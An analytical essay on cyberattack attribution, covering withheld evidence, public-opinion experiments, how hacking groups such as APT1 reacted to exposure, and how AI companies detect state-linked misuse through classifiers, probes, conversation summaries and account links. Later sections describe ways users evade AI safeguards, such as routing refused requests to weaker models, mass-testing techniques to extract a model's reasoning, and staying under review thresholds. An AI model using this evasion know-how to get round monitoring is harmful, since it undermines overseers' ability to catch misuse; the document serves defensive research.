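### Why withheld evidence invites rival stories

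An accusation has to persuade people who can't examine the incident themselves. Egloff argues that the less closely the published evidence fits the conclusion, the more easily others can raise doubts. People accept plenty of claims without evidence because they trust the speaker or the institution, but the public has little past experience on which to base that trust when the claim is a hacking accusation. RAND, an American research organisation, lists strong evidence, a record of accuracy and a transparent method among the things that make an attribution credible.

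Schulzke (2018) argues in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* that when people don't know who is behind an attack, they rely on the few explanations political leaders offer and blame familiar enemies. Schulzke also argues that, over time, this uncertainty encourages conspiratorial thinking. If so, much of a government's audience may settle on a culprit while the government waits for better evidence.

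Egloff describes several groups that use the gap a vague accusation leaves. Some people distrust the government whatever it publishes. After Comey's speech, the security analyst Richard Bejtlich predicted that nothing the FBI said would persuade those he called "Sony truthers". Others have a commercial interest. Two security companies, Norse and Taia Global, drew attention to themselves with rival accounts of the Sony hack. Taia Global, Carr's company, claimed that Russian hackers were in Sony's network, but its source was a Russian hacker who said he had worked for the Russian state.

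The accused government can also use a vague accusation. Accused governments typically deny responsibility, demand proof and turn the complaint against the accuser. North Korea denied hacking Sony, praised the hackers, condemned the film and offered to help investigate. Russia took North Korea's side and criticised the United States for raising tensions without direct evidence. Outsiders learn almost nothing from a denial, because guilty and innocent governments would both issue one. The demand for proof is harder to dismiss, because an innocent government can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen.

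Russia went further in 2016 by inventing a culprit. The GRU used a persona, Guccifer 2.0, to offer journalists real stolen documents as proof that a lone hacker had broken into the DNC, and RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster, spread the story. On January 12, 2017, six days after the intelligence assessment, the GRU used the persona again to deny any link to Russia and allege that the evidence was fake. Information security specialists had identified Guccifer 2.0 as a probable Russian front by late July 2016, but no official accusation supported them for more than two months after that.

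Governments can try to make up for missing evidence by getting allies to join an accusation. In June 2017 NotPetya, destructive malware aimed mainly at Ukraine, spread around the world. Ukraine soon blamed Russia, and security companies linked the malware to the group behind earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Russia denied it. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share signals intelligence, jointly blamed the Russian military. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued that as more states take part in attribution, "we can be more certain of the assessment". This holds only if they examine the evidence separately. If all five relied on the same intercept, their joint accusation would still rest on one piece of evidence.

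Egloff concludes from the Sony, DNC and NotPetya cases that a government can succeed with an accusation without offering specific data. But in the DNC and NotPetya cases, companies had already published technical evidence that the government could build on. The Sony accusation depended more on the government's word, and experts resisted it the most.

### What experiments show about belief

*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) reports two survey experiments with Americans that varied who endorsed a claim about the source of a cyberattack. In one, Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly to endorsements by independent observers. But when the question linked blame to retaliation, Democrats appeared to answer strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal by then-President Trump.

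In the other experiment, Leal and Musgrave compared evaluations by the intelligence community with those by independent experts. Supporters of both parties responded much more favourably to the experts. Leal and Musgrave infer that much of the apparent disagreement between the parties is cheerleading, where people give the answer that suits their side without firmly believing it.

This suggests that a government could gain more from letting a respected outsider examine its evidence than from repeating how confident it is. It doesn't show that publishing more evidence would help, because the amount of published evidence stayed the same across the different endorsements. Respondents who trust an independent expert might also trust one who is wrong, and independent experts disagreed about who was responsible for the Sony hack.

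Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) studied how certain the public wants the government to be before it retaliates in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*. They ran a discrete-choice experiment, in which 2,025 US respondents chose between scenarios that combined several features. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* gives a typical question, in which intelligence sources are 70 percent certain that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom did in the other. The scenarios also differed in the form of retaliation and the chance of escalation. By comparing many such choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

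Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and the researchers estimated that the public needed about 60 percent certainty to support it. That threshold varied with the suspect. At 50 percent certainty, respondents favoured retaliation against China more than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. *Responding to Uncertainty*, another survey study, found that uncertain attribution and late discovery reduce support for retaliation, and that covert physical attacks have a similar effect.

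A government that accuses a familiar rival can win support with weaker evidence, which is worrying because mistakes about rivals may then meet the least resistance. The 60 percent threshold is also hard to apply to real accusations, since officials tend to express their confidence in words rather than percentages, as Comey did with "very high confidence" about Sony. Most cyber accusations don't lead to a vote on retaliation, and someone may believe an accusation but still oppose a response.

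### Should accusers have to show evidence?

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law require governments that publicly accuse another state of a cyberattack to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. A government could still stay silent, and one that made an accusation wouldn't have to publish all its evidence. Companies and research institutes could do much of the checking. Eichensehr points out in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that they often attribute attacks faster and in more detail than governments do.

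One reason for such a rule is that others act on these accusations. After the United States and its allies blamed NotPetya on the Russian military, insurers refused claims for hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, citing exclusions for cyberwar. Eichensehr also argues that states can't develop rules of behaviour for cyberspace unless they reliably know what other states do there.

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands oppose a legal duty to substantiate public accusations, and have argued that public attribution is a political decision. Eichensehr accepts that politics partly determines whether a government makes an accusation, but replies that a government that makes one should substantiate it. This is a good answer to the argument about politics, but the four governments' opposition still makes a legal duty harder to establish. Customary international law grows out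 of what states do and accept as binding, and these governments are among those that make public accusations.

The two sides disagree less about what a good accusation should contain. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Risky business when governments do not attribute state sponsored cyberattacks* notes that the group didn't say how. The phrase "wherever feasible" in the 2021 US statement lets the accuser decide what is feasible.

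The evidence published with an accusation is mainly for other governments, experts and the public, who may be open to persuasion even if the accused government isn't. This answers another objection opponents can raise, that accused governments will deny everything anyway, as Russia presumably would have done over NotPetya however much evidence came with the accusation. The rule also doesn't require enough evidence to satisfy every sceptic. Rogers's list of things that would help convince him about Sony included logs from every proxy and the attacker's laptop.

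The need to protect sources is the more serious objection, though its force varies by case. In the DNC case, companies had corroborated the main finding before the government spoke, so following the rule would have exposed little. Comey's claim about the North Korean addresses would have failed the rule because he published none of them, but he could probably have released them without exposing much more.

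The FBI's original statement about Sony is harder to judge. CrowdStrike, which had its own records of the hackers, supported it, but Rogers, who worked from public material, reached the opposite view. Eichensehr's rule would need to specify whether corroboration by one well-informed company is enough, or whether any competent researcher should be able to repeat the check.

The rule does the most harm when a government knows who is responsible only from an informant or a tapped call. It must then expose the source or make no public accusation, though it could still warn the victim and its allies in private. Silence would prevent some false accusations, but also true ones. In 2016, the GRU used the months without an official accusation to promote its own story.

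## Do state-linked hackers change their behaviour after a report exposes them?

People who argue for withholding evidence often assume that hackers will read a report and change any behaviour it shows investigators can detect. The American security company Mandiant took this risk in February 2013, when it published a report on a Chinese hacking group it called APT1. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled hackers who can stay in a victim's network for months or years, often on behalf of a government. Mandiant kept watching the group, and other researchers have since studied hundreds of other groups.

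### Mandiant and APT1

Mandiant's report linked APT1 to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, and traced the group's thefts from 141 organisations since 2006. Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with the report, including domain names, file hashes and encryption certificates. It also described over 40 families of malware and published videos of the hackers at work.

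Mandiant had traditionally kept such intelligence to itself. In *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, McWhorter (2013) explained that the company had weighed the benefits of publishing against "the risk of losing much of our ability to collect intelligence" on the group. It published because the indicators would help defenders and because, without a solid link to China, people could go on dismissing the thefts as uncoordinated crime.

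The group reacted within a day, according to *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*, a Mandiant presentation (Essner, 2014). On Monday, February 18, the hackers worked as usual. Mandiant released the report at 10 that evening, US Eastern time. On Tuesday they took their domains out of use, changed the registration records, deleted their tools and working folders from victims' computers, and planted new backdoors (hidden ways of getting back in). Essner described this as the group invoking an "action plan", so it may have prepared for exposure.

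Mandiant measured how long the disruption lasted by counting command-and-control sessions, the connections through which hackers direct malware inside a victim's network. It compared the count with the previous three years, which mattered because the report came out just after the Chinese New Year holidays, when a lull was normal. According to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying*, APT1 waited one to two months before resuming any operations. SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) reported that the group needed about 160 days to return to normal. A second Chinese group, APT12, took about 150 days after reports that it had hacked The New York Times, and by midsummer it was busier than in 2011 or 2012.

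APT1 replaced only the infrastructure that Mandiant had exposed, a response Essner summed up as "Only adjust disclosed portions". According to Essner, the indicators Mandiant had not released stayed the same. The group did not change its targets or techniques either. A year later, Mandiant could still recognise the group and count its sessions, so it seems to have lost less than it had feared. Holding some indicators back probably helped, because the hackers could not know which of their other servers Mandiant had found. Even so, Essner warned that public disclosures make detection harder.

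Observers disagreed about the size of the reaction. SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Still Operating Same Modus Operandi* quotes the security company Cyber Squared, which saw "little change" in late April 2013. A few weeks later, Mandiant said that APT1 had abandoned "the vast majority" of the exposed infrastructure and was moving to new tools, but that the more than 20 other Chinese groups it followed showed no significant change (SecurityWeek, *China's APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*). By 2014, Essner was saying that all the Chinese groups had reacted together, and that this confirmed the attribution to the state. Mandiant's 2013 and 2014 statements are hard to reconcile, unless its analysts noticed the wider reaction only in hindsight. Mandiant (2013) had also cautioned in its original report that it had probably observed "only a small fraction" of APT1's spying.

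### What other exposed groups did

Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), by nine graduate students, examined whether other groups had reacted in the same way. It refers to nine groups but profiles eight, seven with links to governments and one criminal. The students built a timeline of each group's activity from public sources and interviewed experts to test what they had inferred from the timelines. They counted a disclosure only if it exposed a group's tools, techniques, distinctive traces or members. They left out reports that gave only domains, IP addresses or file hashes, which they thought were too easy to replace for their exposure to cause much trouble.

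| Group | Link, according to the students | Clearest reaction to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Chinese military | Paused for about a month in 2013; no recognisable activity after a US indictment in May 2014 |
| APT10 | China's Ministry of State Security | Paused for at least seven weeks in 2017; apparently inactive from a US indictment in December 2018 until at least April 2020 |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence (GRU) | Paused for about three months after a US indictment in 2018 |
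| APT29 | Russian civilian intelligence | No clear reaction |
| APT33 | Probably a proxy for Iran | No clear match between its pauses and the disclosures |
| APT34 | Probably a proxy for Iran | Paused for eight to ten weeks after a large leak that identified members |
| APT38 | North Korean intelligence | Continued to operate |
| Cobalt | Criminal | None; reports came out after its operations had ended |

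Most pauses after exposure lasted about two months or less. APT1's disruption may have lasted longer because Mandiant's report was the first of its kind, the group had to rewrite its custom malware, and the Chinese government cared about its reputation. Russia, by contrast, may have welcomed the publicity. APT29, one of the two groups in the Democratic National Committee's network in 2016, used news about its own hacking as bait in later phishing emails.

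APT1 does not seem to have replaced everything Mandiant had exposed. According to the students' timeline, the security company ThreatConnect found in March 2014 that the group was using domains Mandiant's report had listed a year earlier. Some of the hackers evidently thought few victims would check for them.

APT10 paused in 2017 after the accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems published a report called *Operation Cloud Hopper*. PwC coordinated the release with the victims so that they could remove the hackers from their networks at the same time. But APT10 was back at full strength about ten weeks later. The students suggest that reports generally became less disruptive from around 2014, because hackers had begun to develop new tools continuously and could switch to them when a report named the old ones.

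All the groups that carried on became more capable over time, and the students argue that disclosure helped push them to improve. That is plausible, but the students had no comparison group of similar, unexposed hackers, and hackers with steady government funding might have improved anyway. A pause after a report may also have another cause. APT29 went quiet after a detailed report in September 2015, but several of its campaigns were ending around then, and the students put the lull down to chance.

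The sample may also make hackers look more resilient than they are, because the students picked well-known groups that had been through many public disclosures. Little more would have been written about a group that gave up after its first exposure, so it probably wouldn't have made the list.

### Were the published indicators still in use?

Two studies from 2025 looked for the hackers' servers and domains in network records. One tested a belief behind US policy, that hackers must spend time and money replacing a tool or server once defenders can block it. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and cyber defence force, has published foreign hackers' malware since 2018, partly "to impose costs" on them.

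In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology reasoned that if the theory is right, hackers should abandon a server or domain after somebody publishes it. They took indicators that two leading threat intelligence companies had sent to customers, and a partner organisation searched for them in almost a year of traffic logs from several government networks. The logs already existed, so the researchers could see whether an indicator had appeared before publication as well as after. Their main analysis covered the 50 days before and the 50 days after publication, and they repeated it with periods of up to 150 days.

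The main analysis covered about 248,000 indicators. Of these, 81 percent last appeared before the companies published them, and the median last appearance was 27 days before publication. When the researchers compared each indicator with itself over time, its chance of appearing on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication. But appearances had peaked about 30 days before publication and were already falling, so the researchers didn't conclude that publication had caused the drop.

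These figures have limited bearing on state-linked hackers. Nearly all the indicators were IP addresses from one of the two companies, and only 16 were tagged as linked to espionage. Some matches were probably innocent traffic, and an address that disappeared from these networks could still have been in use against someone else. The companies also sent the indicators to paying customers, whereas Mandiant published its list publicly. In the main supplier's own data, addresses had appeared on public blocklists about 30 days before the supplier listed them, so some hackers may have been reacting to an earlier publication that the study didn't count.

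*From Concealment to Exposure* (Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2025) examines 31,398 domain names from 2,188 public reports, published between 2013 and 2025, on 405 hacking groups. It uses historical internet records to find the IP addresses each domain had pointed to.

Many of those addresses had nothing to do with an attack. A domain may have belonged to someone else before the hackers bought it, shown only a holding page for months, or passed to a security company after its discovery. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning program to pick out the addresses that the hackers had used. On two sets of records not used in training, its choices matched those of human analysts at least 91 percent of the time.

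By the date of the first public report, 73.6 percent of the attack addresses no longer had the hackers' domains pointing to them. On average, the hackers had pointed a domain to an address 317 days before the report, and the link was last visible 173 days before it.

A domain can move to a new address while the operation continues, so this figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the operations had ended. Avgetidis and colleagues also left out the 5 percent of domains that had used the most addresses. Most of these belonged to Gamaredon, which keeps using its domains long after reports have named them. The Delft data also suggest that domains can keep appearing after publication. Among 92 newly registered domains, a small sample, the median last appearance came 28 days after publication.

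The two studies weaken arguments on both sides of the disclosure debate. If hackers stopped using an address months ago, publishing it will do little to hamper investigators or disrupt the hackers. People who want to keep an indicator secret fear that hackers will abandon it once it is published, leaving investigators with one less way to find them, while people who want to publish hope that abandoning it will force hackers to spend time and money.

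This applies only to indicators that somebody chose to publish. An investigator may release addresses that are no longer in use and withhold those that are, and neither study could observe what was withheld. Mandiant's experience suggests that this choice matters, because APT1 did not change the indicators that were unreleased. An old detail can also reveal a method that still works, as the two-year-old searches in the 2018 indictment of GRU officers may have done.

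Bouwman and colleagues offer another interpretation, under which the theory of imposing costs could still be partly right. Hackers may expect exposure and therefore replace their servers early, as email spammers do. In that case, each report would have little effect, but regular reporting would make hacking more expensive for all hackers. The same data would also fit hackers who finish a job and move on, or who notice that a victim has found them. To separate these explanations, the threat intelligence companies would have to withhold randomly chosen indicators and compare them with published ones, which would leave some customers less protected.

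Old indicators are still useful to victims. An organisation can search its stored logs for a published address and discover that hackers broke in the year before. Avgetidis and colleagues estimate that an organisation would need to keep logs for 19 to 25 months to catch 90 percent of the attack addresses.

### Which details are hardest to replace?

Soon after the APT1 report, the security analyst David Bianco noticed that defenders were searching their networks for the domains Mandiant had listed but paying much less attention to an appendix on how the group's tools behaved. Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble hackers have when defenders can detect and block each one, with the easiest to replace at the bottom.

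| Level, from the bottom up | Example | What hackers must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The fingerprint of a malware file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | The address of a server | Use another server or a proxy |
| Domain names | The web address of a phishing page | Register and host a new domain, which can take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Network and host artefacts | An odd browser name that a tool gives when it contacts a website | Work out what gave the tool away, then fix it |
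| Tools | A program for cracking passwords | Find or write another program and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Emailing a chosen employee a booby-trapped PDF | Learn a new way of working |

Likewise, a banned user of an AI model can get a new email address more easily than they can change their working habits.

The pyramid's ranking describes what happens when defenders respond, and publication alone may not make them do so. Mandiant published APT1's techniques as well as its servers. A year later the group had replaced the servers and kept the techniques, presumably because too few victims could recognise and stop them. Attackers may therefore keep using a hard-to-replace technique after it is published, so the top of the pyramid is not necessarily what an investigator should guard most closely, even though losing a technique would hurt the investigator more than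 losing an address.

Another weakness of techniques as evidence is that many groups share them. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) searched two public databases of hacking groups, MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia, for behaviour associated with only one group. Of the 152 groups in ATT&CK, 52 (34 percent) had at least one technique listed for no other group. The most common technique, getting someone to open a malicious file, appeared in the profiles of 79 groups.

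Software was more distinctive, at least in ATT&CK, where 73 percent of groups used at least one program that no other group did. In Malpedia, which covers 800 groups, the figure was only 24 percent. Even when the databases were combined and supplemented with more techniques from the underlying reports and the software flaws each group had exploited, 64 percent of the groups had no behaviour unique to them.

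The databases contain only what somebody has reported, and they have little on obscure groups. More reports could reveal a habit unique to one group, or show that several groups share a habit that looked unique. The count also covers only single behaviours, so a combination of common ones might still identify a group.

The finding by Saha and colleagues is consistent with Bianco's ranking, because a defender can stop a booby-trapped PDF without knowing who sent it. But it does mean that attribution can become harder after a group replaces its servers. If investigators relied on the old domains to tie a break-in to a particular group, the remaining techniques may reveal an attack but not who is behind it. An easily replaced indicator can therefore be worth protecting for attribution even when it is of little use for defence.

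### Did they stop, or become harder to see?

An exposed group can stop for good, pause, replace only what the report named, or change in ways that make it harder to track.

The evidence that groups stop for good is weak. In the Columbia study, only APT1 and APT10 disappeared. Both had paused after company reports and then returned, and they disappeared after later US indictments. The students thought the groups' staff had probably moved to other Chinese units. APT1 also disappeared while China was reorganising its military hackers and President Xi was cracking down on corruption, which in these units often meant hackers stealing for their own profit.

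An Iranian group called Operation Cleaver also vanished after a report in late 2014. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* describes BAE Systems' later review of the case. Iranian hacking of aerospace, defence and energy companies re-emerged around autumn 2015, about when a group called OilRig, also known as APT34, appeared. The leading theory was that Cleaver's members had regrouped as OilRig, but BAE Systems could not confirm it.

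The evidence that hackers pause their operations after being exposed is stronger. Analysts saw pauses by APT1, APT10, APT28 and APT34, though mostly after an indictment or an unusually detailed disclosure. Many ordinary reports had no visible effect. The evidence that hackers replace only what a report names is more direct but comes mainly from APT1, where Mandiant could compare the indicators it had published with those it had kept private. The two 2025 studies suggest that hackers often replace addresses before any report appears, so even those who change them right after a report may have been about to do so anyway.

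Investigators have most reason to fear that exposure will make a group harder to track. After the 2017 report, APT10 separated its campaigns, using different tools and infrastructure for different targets. BAE Systems then found the group's operations more difficult to map, because investigators could no longer follow one campaign to the next as easily.

Hackers who hide well enough appear to have stopped. Many analysts believed that APT29 had gone inactive after early 2017, but in October 2019 the security company ESET reported that the group had kept running campaigns with new tools. The other evidence could also miss hidden activity. Mandiant could count only the sessions it could see, the Columbia students relied on what others had noticed, and the 2025 studies began with indicators that somebody had already found. Some of the recorded pauses may therefore have been periods when the hackers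 kept working undetected.

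## How does an AI company detect state-linked users, and which signals are fragile?

Mandiant tracked hackers through their servers and malware, whereas an AI company starts with its own customers. Most of its detection signals show only that someone is writing malware, connecting from a country the company doesn't serve, or running many accounts together. These signals don't point to a government, so investigators then have to find out who the user works for.

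### Accounts and requests

Some signals come from account, payment and network data. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), investigators compare an account's activity with typical use and look for anomalies such as sudden spikes. In one case, Anthropic found an account that had been opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory that studies relatives of the smallpox virus. The account data pointed to a reseller, but the link to a state appeared only in the text of the application.

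Users often reveal who they are in their requests. The operators of three Iranian propaganda campaigns used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to access Claude, but repeatedly told it where they were and which institution they worked for. Language and working hours are weaker clues. OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and worked hours that fit East Asian time zones. It considered this activity consistent with North Korean hackers but did not attribute the accounts to them.

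A single request may show no sign of misuse. A Russian buyer who was arranging to get around European export controls asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which any purchasing department might need. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request alone.

### Classifiers and probes

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and harmful, often by scoring it. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers, and several can run on a conversation at once, each to detect a different kind of harm. When one flags a request, the company can steer Claude's answer with added instructions, stop the answer, or investigate the account.

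Running a second language model over every request takes a lot of computation. A probe is a much smaller program that reads the original model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The original model already produces these numbers, so a probe adds very little extra work.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. For each token (a word or part of a word), the simplest kind of probe multiplies each of the model's activations, *x*, by a weight learned in training, *w*, and adds up the results to get one number, *w·x*. It then averages these numbers over the whole prompt and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the company can step in.

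Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model and used two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold go through, and those that score above the upper threshold count as attacks. The language model judges only the requests in between. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, even though it used the language model for fewer than 10 percent of requests.

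Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini, but the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting to the defence.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system for Claude. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one high-risk vulnerability. These tests measured how well the system blocks dangerous answers, so they provide little evidence of how well it finds a covert operator whose requests all look ordinary.

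### Summaries and clusters

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic tries to tell the difference.

A language model first summarizes each exchange, recording what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report grades the potential harm and cites typical exchanges so a person can check it. Staff compared a sample of the individual summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the user was doing harm.

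The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. Companies can use summaries to clear wrongly flagged users too. In its work on nuclear safeguards, Anthropic used the system to review several exchanges together and found that some its classifier had flagged were harmless discussions of current events.

An earlier Anthropic system, Clio (2024), groups conversations from many users by topic. This can show that a type of use is growing, whereas hierarchical summarization gives a close view of what an individual user is doing.

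### Links between accounts and outside tips

Once investigators have one account, they look for others that share its infrastructure or habits. Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations had connected through the same commercial VPN address. A shared address is weak evidence on its own, because many unrelated customers can use the same one. Links between accounts can also expose users that a content filter would miss. Of nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a Russian team building attack drones, eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

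Other leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the company discovered many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean IT workers through public reporting, then found more through private exchanges with other investigators. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for stolen credentials and for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI got one lead by chance when a scam operation sending bulk text messages to US phone numbers texted an OpenAI investigator.

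### From a flag to an investigation

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators who receive a lead review the activity, work out who is behind it if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the classifiers and other safeguards. Sumers and colleagues give more detail on the review for the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. A reviewer reads the report on an account and, if it suggests a violation, checks the exchanges it cites and a random sample of the user's other requests. The random sample presumably helps the reviewer notice if the cited exchanges are unrepresentative.

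The grant application on the mosquito-borne virus shows why people need to investigate even after a filter blocks a request. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff still investigated because of the research topic and the military institute. They found that the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

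Anthropic has also searched by institution, covering 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a link to a state is a poor signal of misuse.

### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers matched what each user did to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK database and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

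Several signals that investigators traditionally rely on were weak. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether someone used the chat window, the coding tool or a direct software connection also made little difference.

Users' requests were more informative. The 54 who used Claude for lateral movement (going from one computer to others inside a hacked network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) warns that this kind of signal is "already eroding", because more users are asking for help inside hacked networks. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent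 in the second, although Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain part of the increase.

They expect orchestration to be a longer-lasting signal. In orchestration, a user builds software around the model so that it carries out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. The state-sponsored hackers Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had a risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to cover behaviour associated with high risk scores.

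The study covered only accounts that were already banned, so it can't show how well any of these signals separates hackers from legitimate users, such as security testers, who may also ask for help with lateral movement. It also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it may have missed users who revealed little. The link between lateral movement and risk may be partly circular, because the risk scoring gives lateral movement a high weight.

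### How users have adapted

The best-documented changes in users' behavior followed bans and blocked requests, although most of these users were companies or criminals rather than state-linked operators. For example, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which quickly responded by moving its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

Stronger safeguards have also pushed users towards other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. Fable's safeguards hampered the attempt, and Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and a model from another American company because they thought these models had weaker safeguards.

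Before the ban, the platform behind the virus application was already sending a competitor's model some of the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, its developers expanded this routing and wrote a test that failed if such a request still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The refusals probably mattered more than the ban, since the platform had started avoiding them earlier.

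Changes caused by a publication are harder to find. OpenAI saw scammers who were probably in Cambodia ask ChatGPT to remove em dashes, which many people online had come to see as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI thought the scammers might have been reacting to online discussion of em dashes or to earlier disruptions of their work.

Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI banned and wrote about in October 2024, later returned to ChatGPT but made far fewer images. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the reports, but both companies' disruption of the operation or its move into video could also explain the drop.

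Both examples concern features that anyone could see in the finished text or images. Neither shows a user changing behaviour because a company revealed a private detection signal. Companies rarely reveal such signals, so the lack of examples doesn't mean revealing them would be safe.

### Which signals are fragile?

The table compares the signals. An asterisk marks an entry supported by a case or study described above. The other entries are inferences from how each signal works.

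| Signal | What disclosure would teach the actor | Cost of changing | Could the company rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and network data | Which details looked suspicious | Low for an actor with spare accounts* | Partly, by looking for new oddities or checking identities |
| Content of requests | Which phrase, habit or task stood out | Low for a habit*, high for the purpose of the work | Not for a habit that has gone; usually for the purpose |
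| Classifiers | What kind of text raises the score | Moderate; the actor can also use another model* | Yes, by retraining* |
| Probes | That the company reads the model's activations; details of the weights would teach much more | Unclear; probably high without the weights | Yes, by retraining* |
| Summaries and clusters | That the company can see a pattern across conversations | High if the pattern is part of the work | Yes, by changing the instructions or categories |
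| Links between accounts | Which shared detail connected them | Moderate, because keeping accounts separate takes money and discipline | Partly, if the actor leaves another link |
| Outside tips | Who else is watching, and perhaps where | Depends on what the source saw | Usually only with the source's help |

The most fragile signals are accidental features of an operation, such as an odd phrase or a shared connection, because the actor can remove them without changing the work. Signals that come from the work itself last longer. Bianco's Pyramid of Pain similarly ranks techniques above IP addresses because techniques are harder for an attacker to change.

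However, AI may be making some changes easier. The Russian-speaking operator who hijacked hotel Wi-Fi used AI agents to check whether security products recognised the malware, and to rebuild it until they no longer did. If operators can automate changes to their accounts and requests in the same way, the changes in the table will take less effort.

Companies can rebuild some signals quickly. After banning a criminal who had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that kind of activity, along with another detection method. Such a classifier can find similar crimes, but it may not show that the same person has returned.

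### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret, and users should be able to change it easily. If detection worked the same way, a company could publish how its detection works without helping the people it is looking for evade it.

AI companies already follow part of this advice. An attacker can't learn a working probe's weights from the equations that Kramár and colleagues published. Sumers and colleagues explained how Anthropic's summaries work but withheld the exact instructions to the summarizer, to reduce the risk of attacks on it. An operator who reads either paper learns roughly how the monitoring works, but not what exposed a particular account.

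A classifier's details are easier to guess than a cipher key. A good key is random, so knowing a message's purpose doesn't help anyone guess the key. But a malware classifier has to react to malware, so an attacker can guess much of what it looks for. Attackers can also experiment on the live system. Anthropic caught one AI developer sending more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. So keeping a classifier secret may only slow a determined attacker, though the experiments can give the attacker away.

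Publishing a threshold does more harm than publishing the design, because it tells operators how much they can do before anyone looks. If a company announces that it reviews every account with more than 50 flagged requests a week, an operator can stop at 50. The company can secretly lower the limit to 30, but then it has to review more innocent customers.

A feature that distinguishes one operator from others is harder to replace. Suppose the company reveals that it recognised an operator who misspelled the same ministry's name in every document. Once the operator corrects the spelling, the company can no longer use it to identify new documents. If the misspelling was also the only link between the operator's old and new accounts, the company also loses its way of connecting them.

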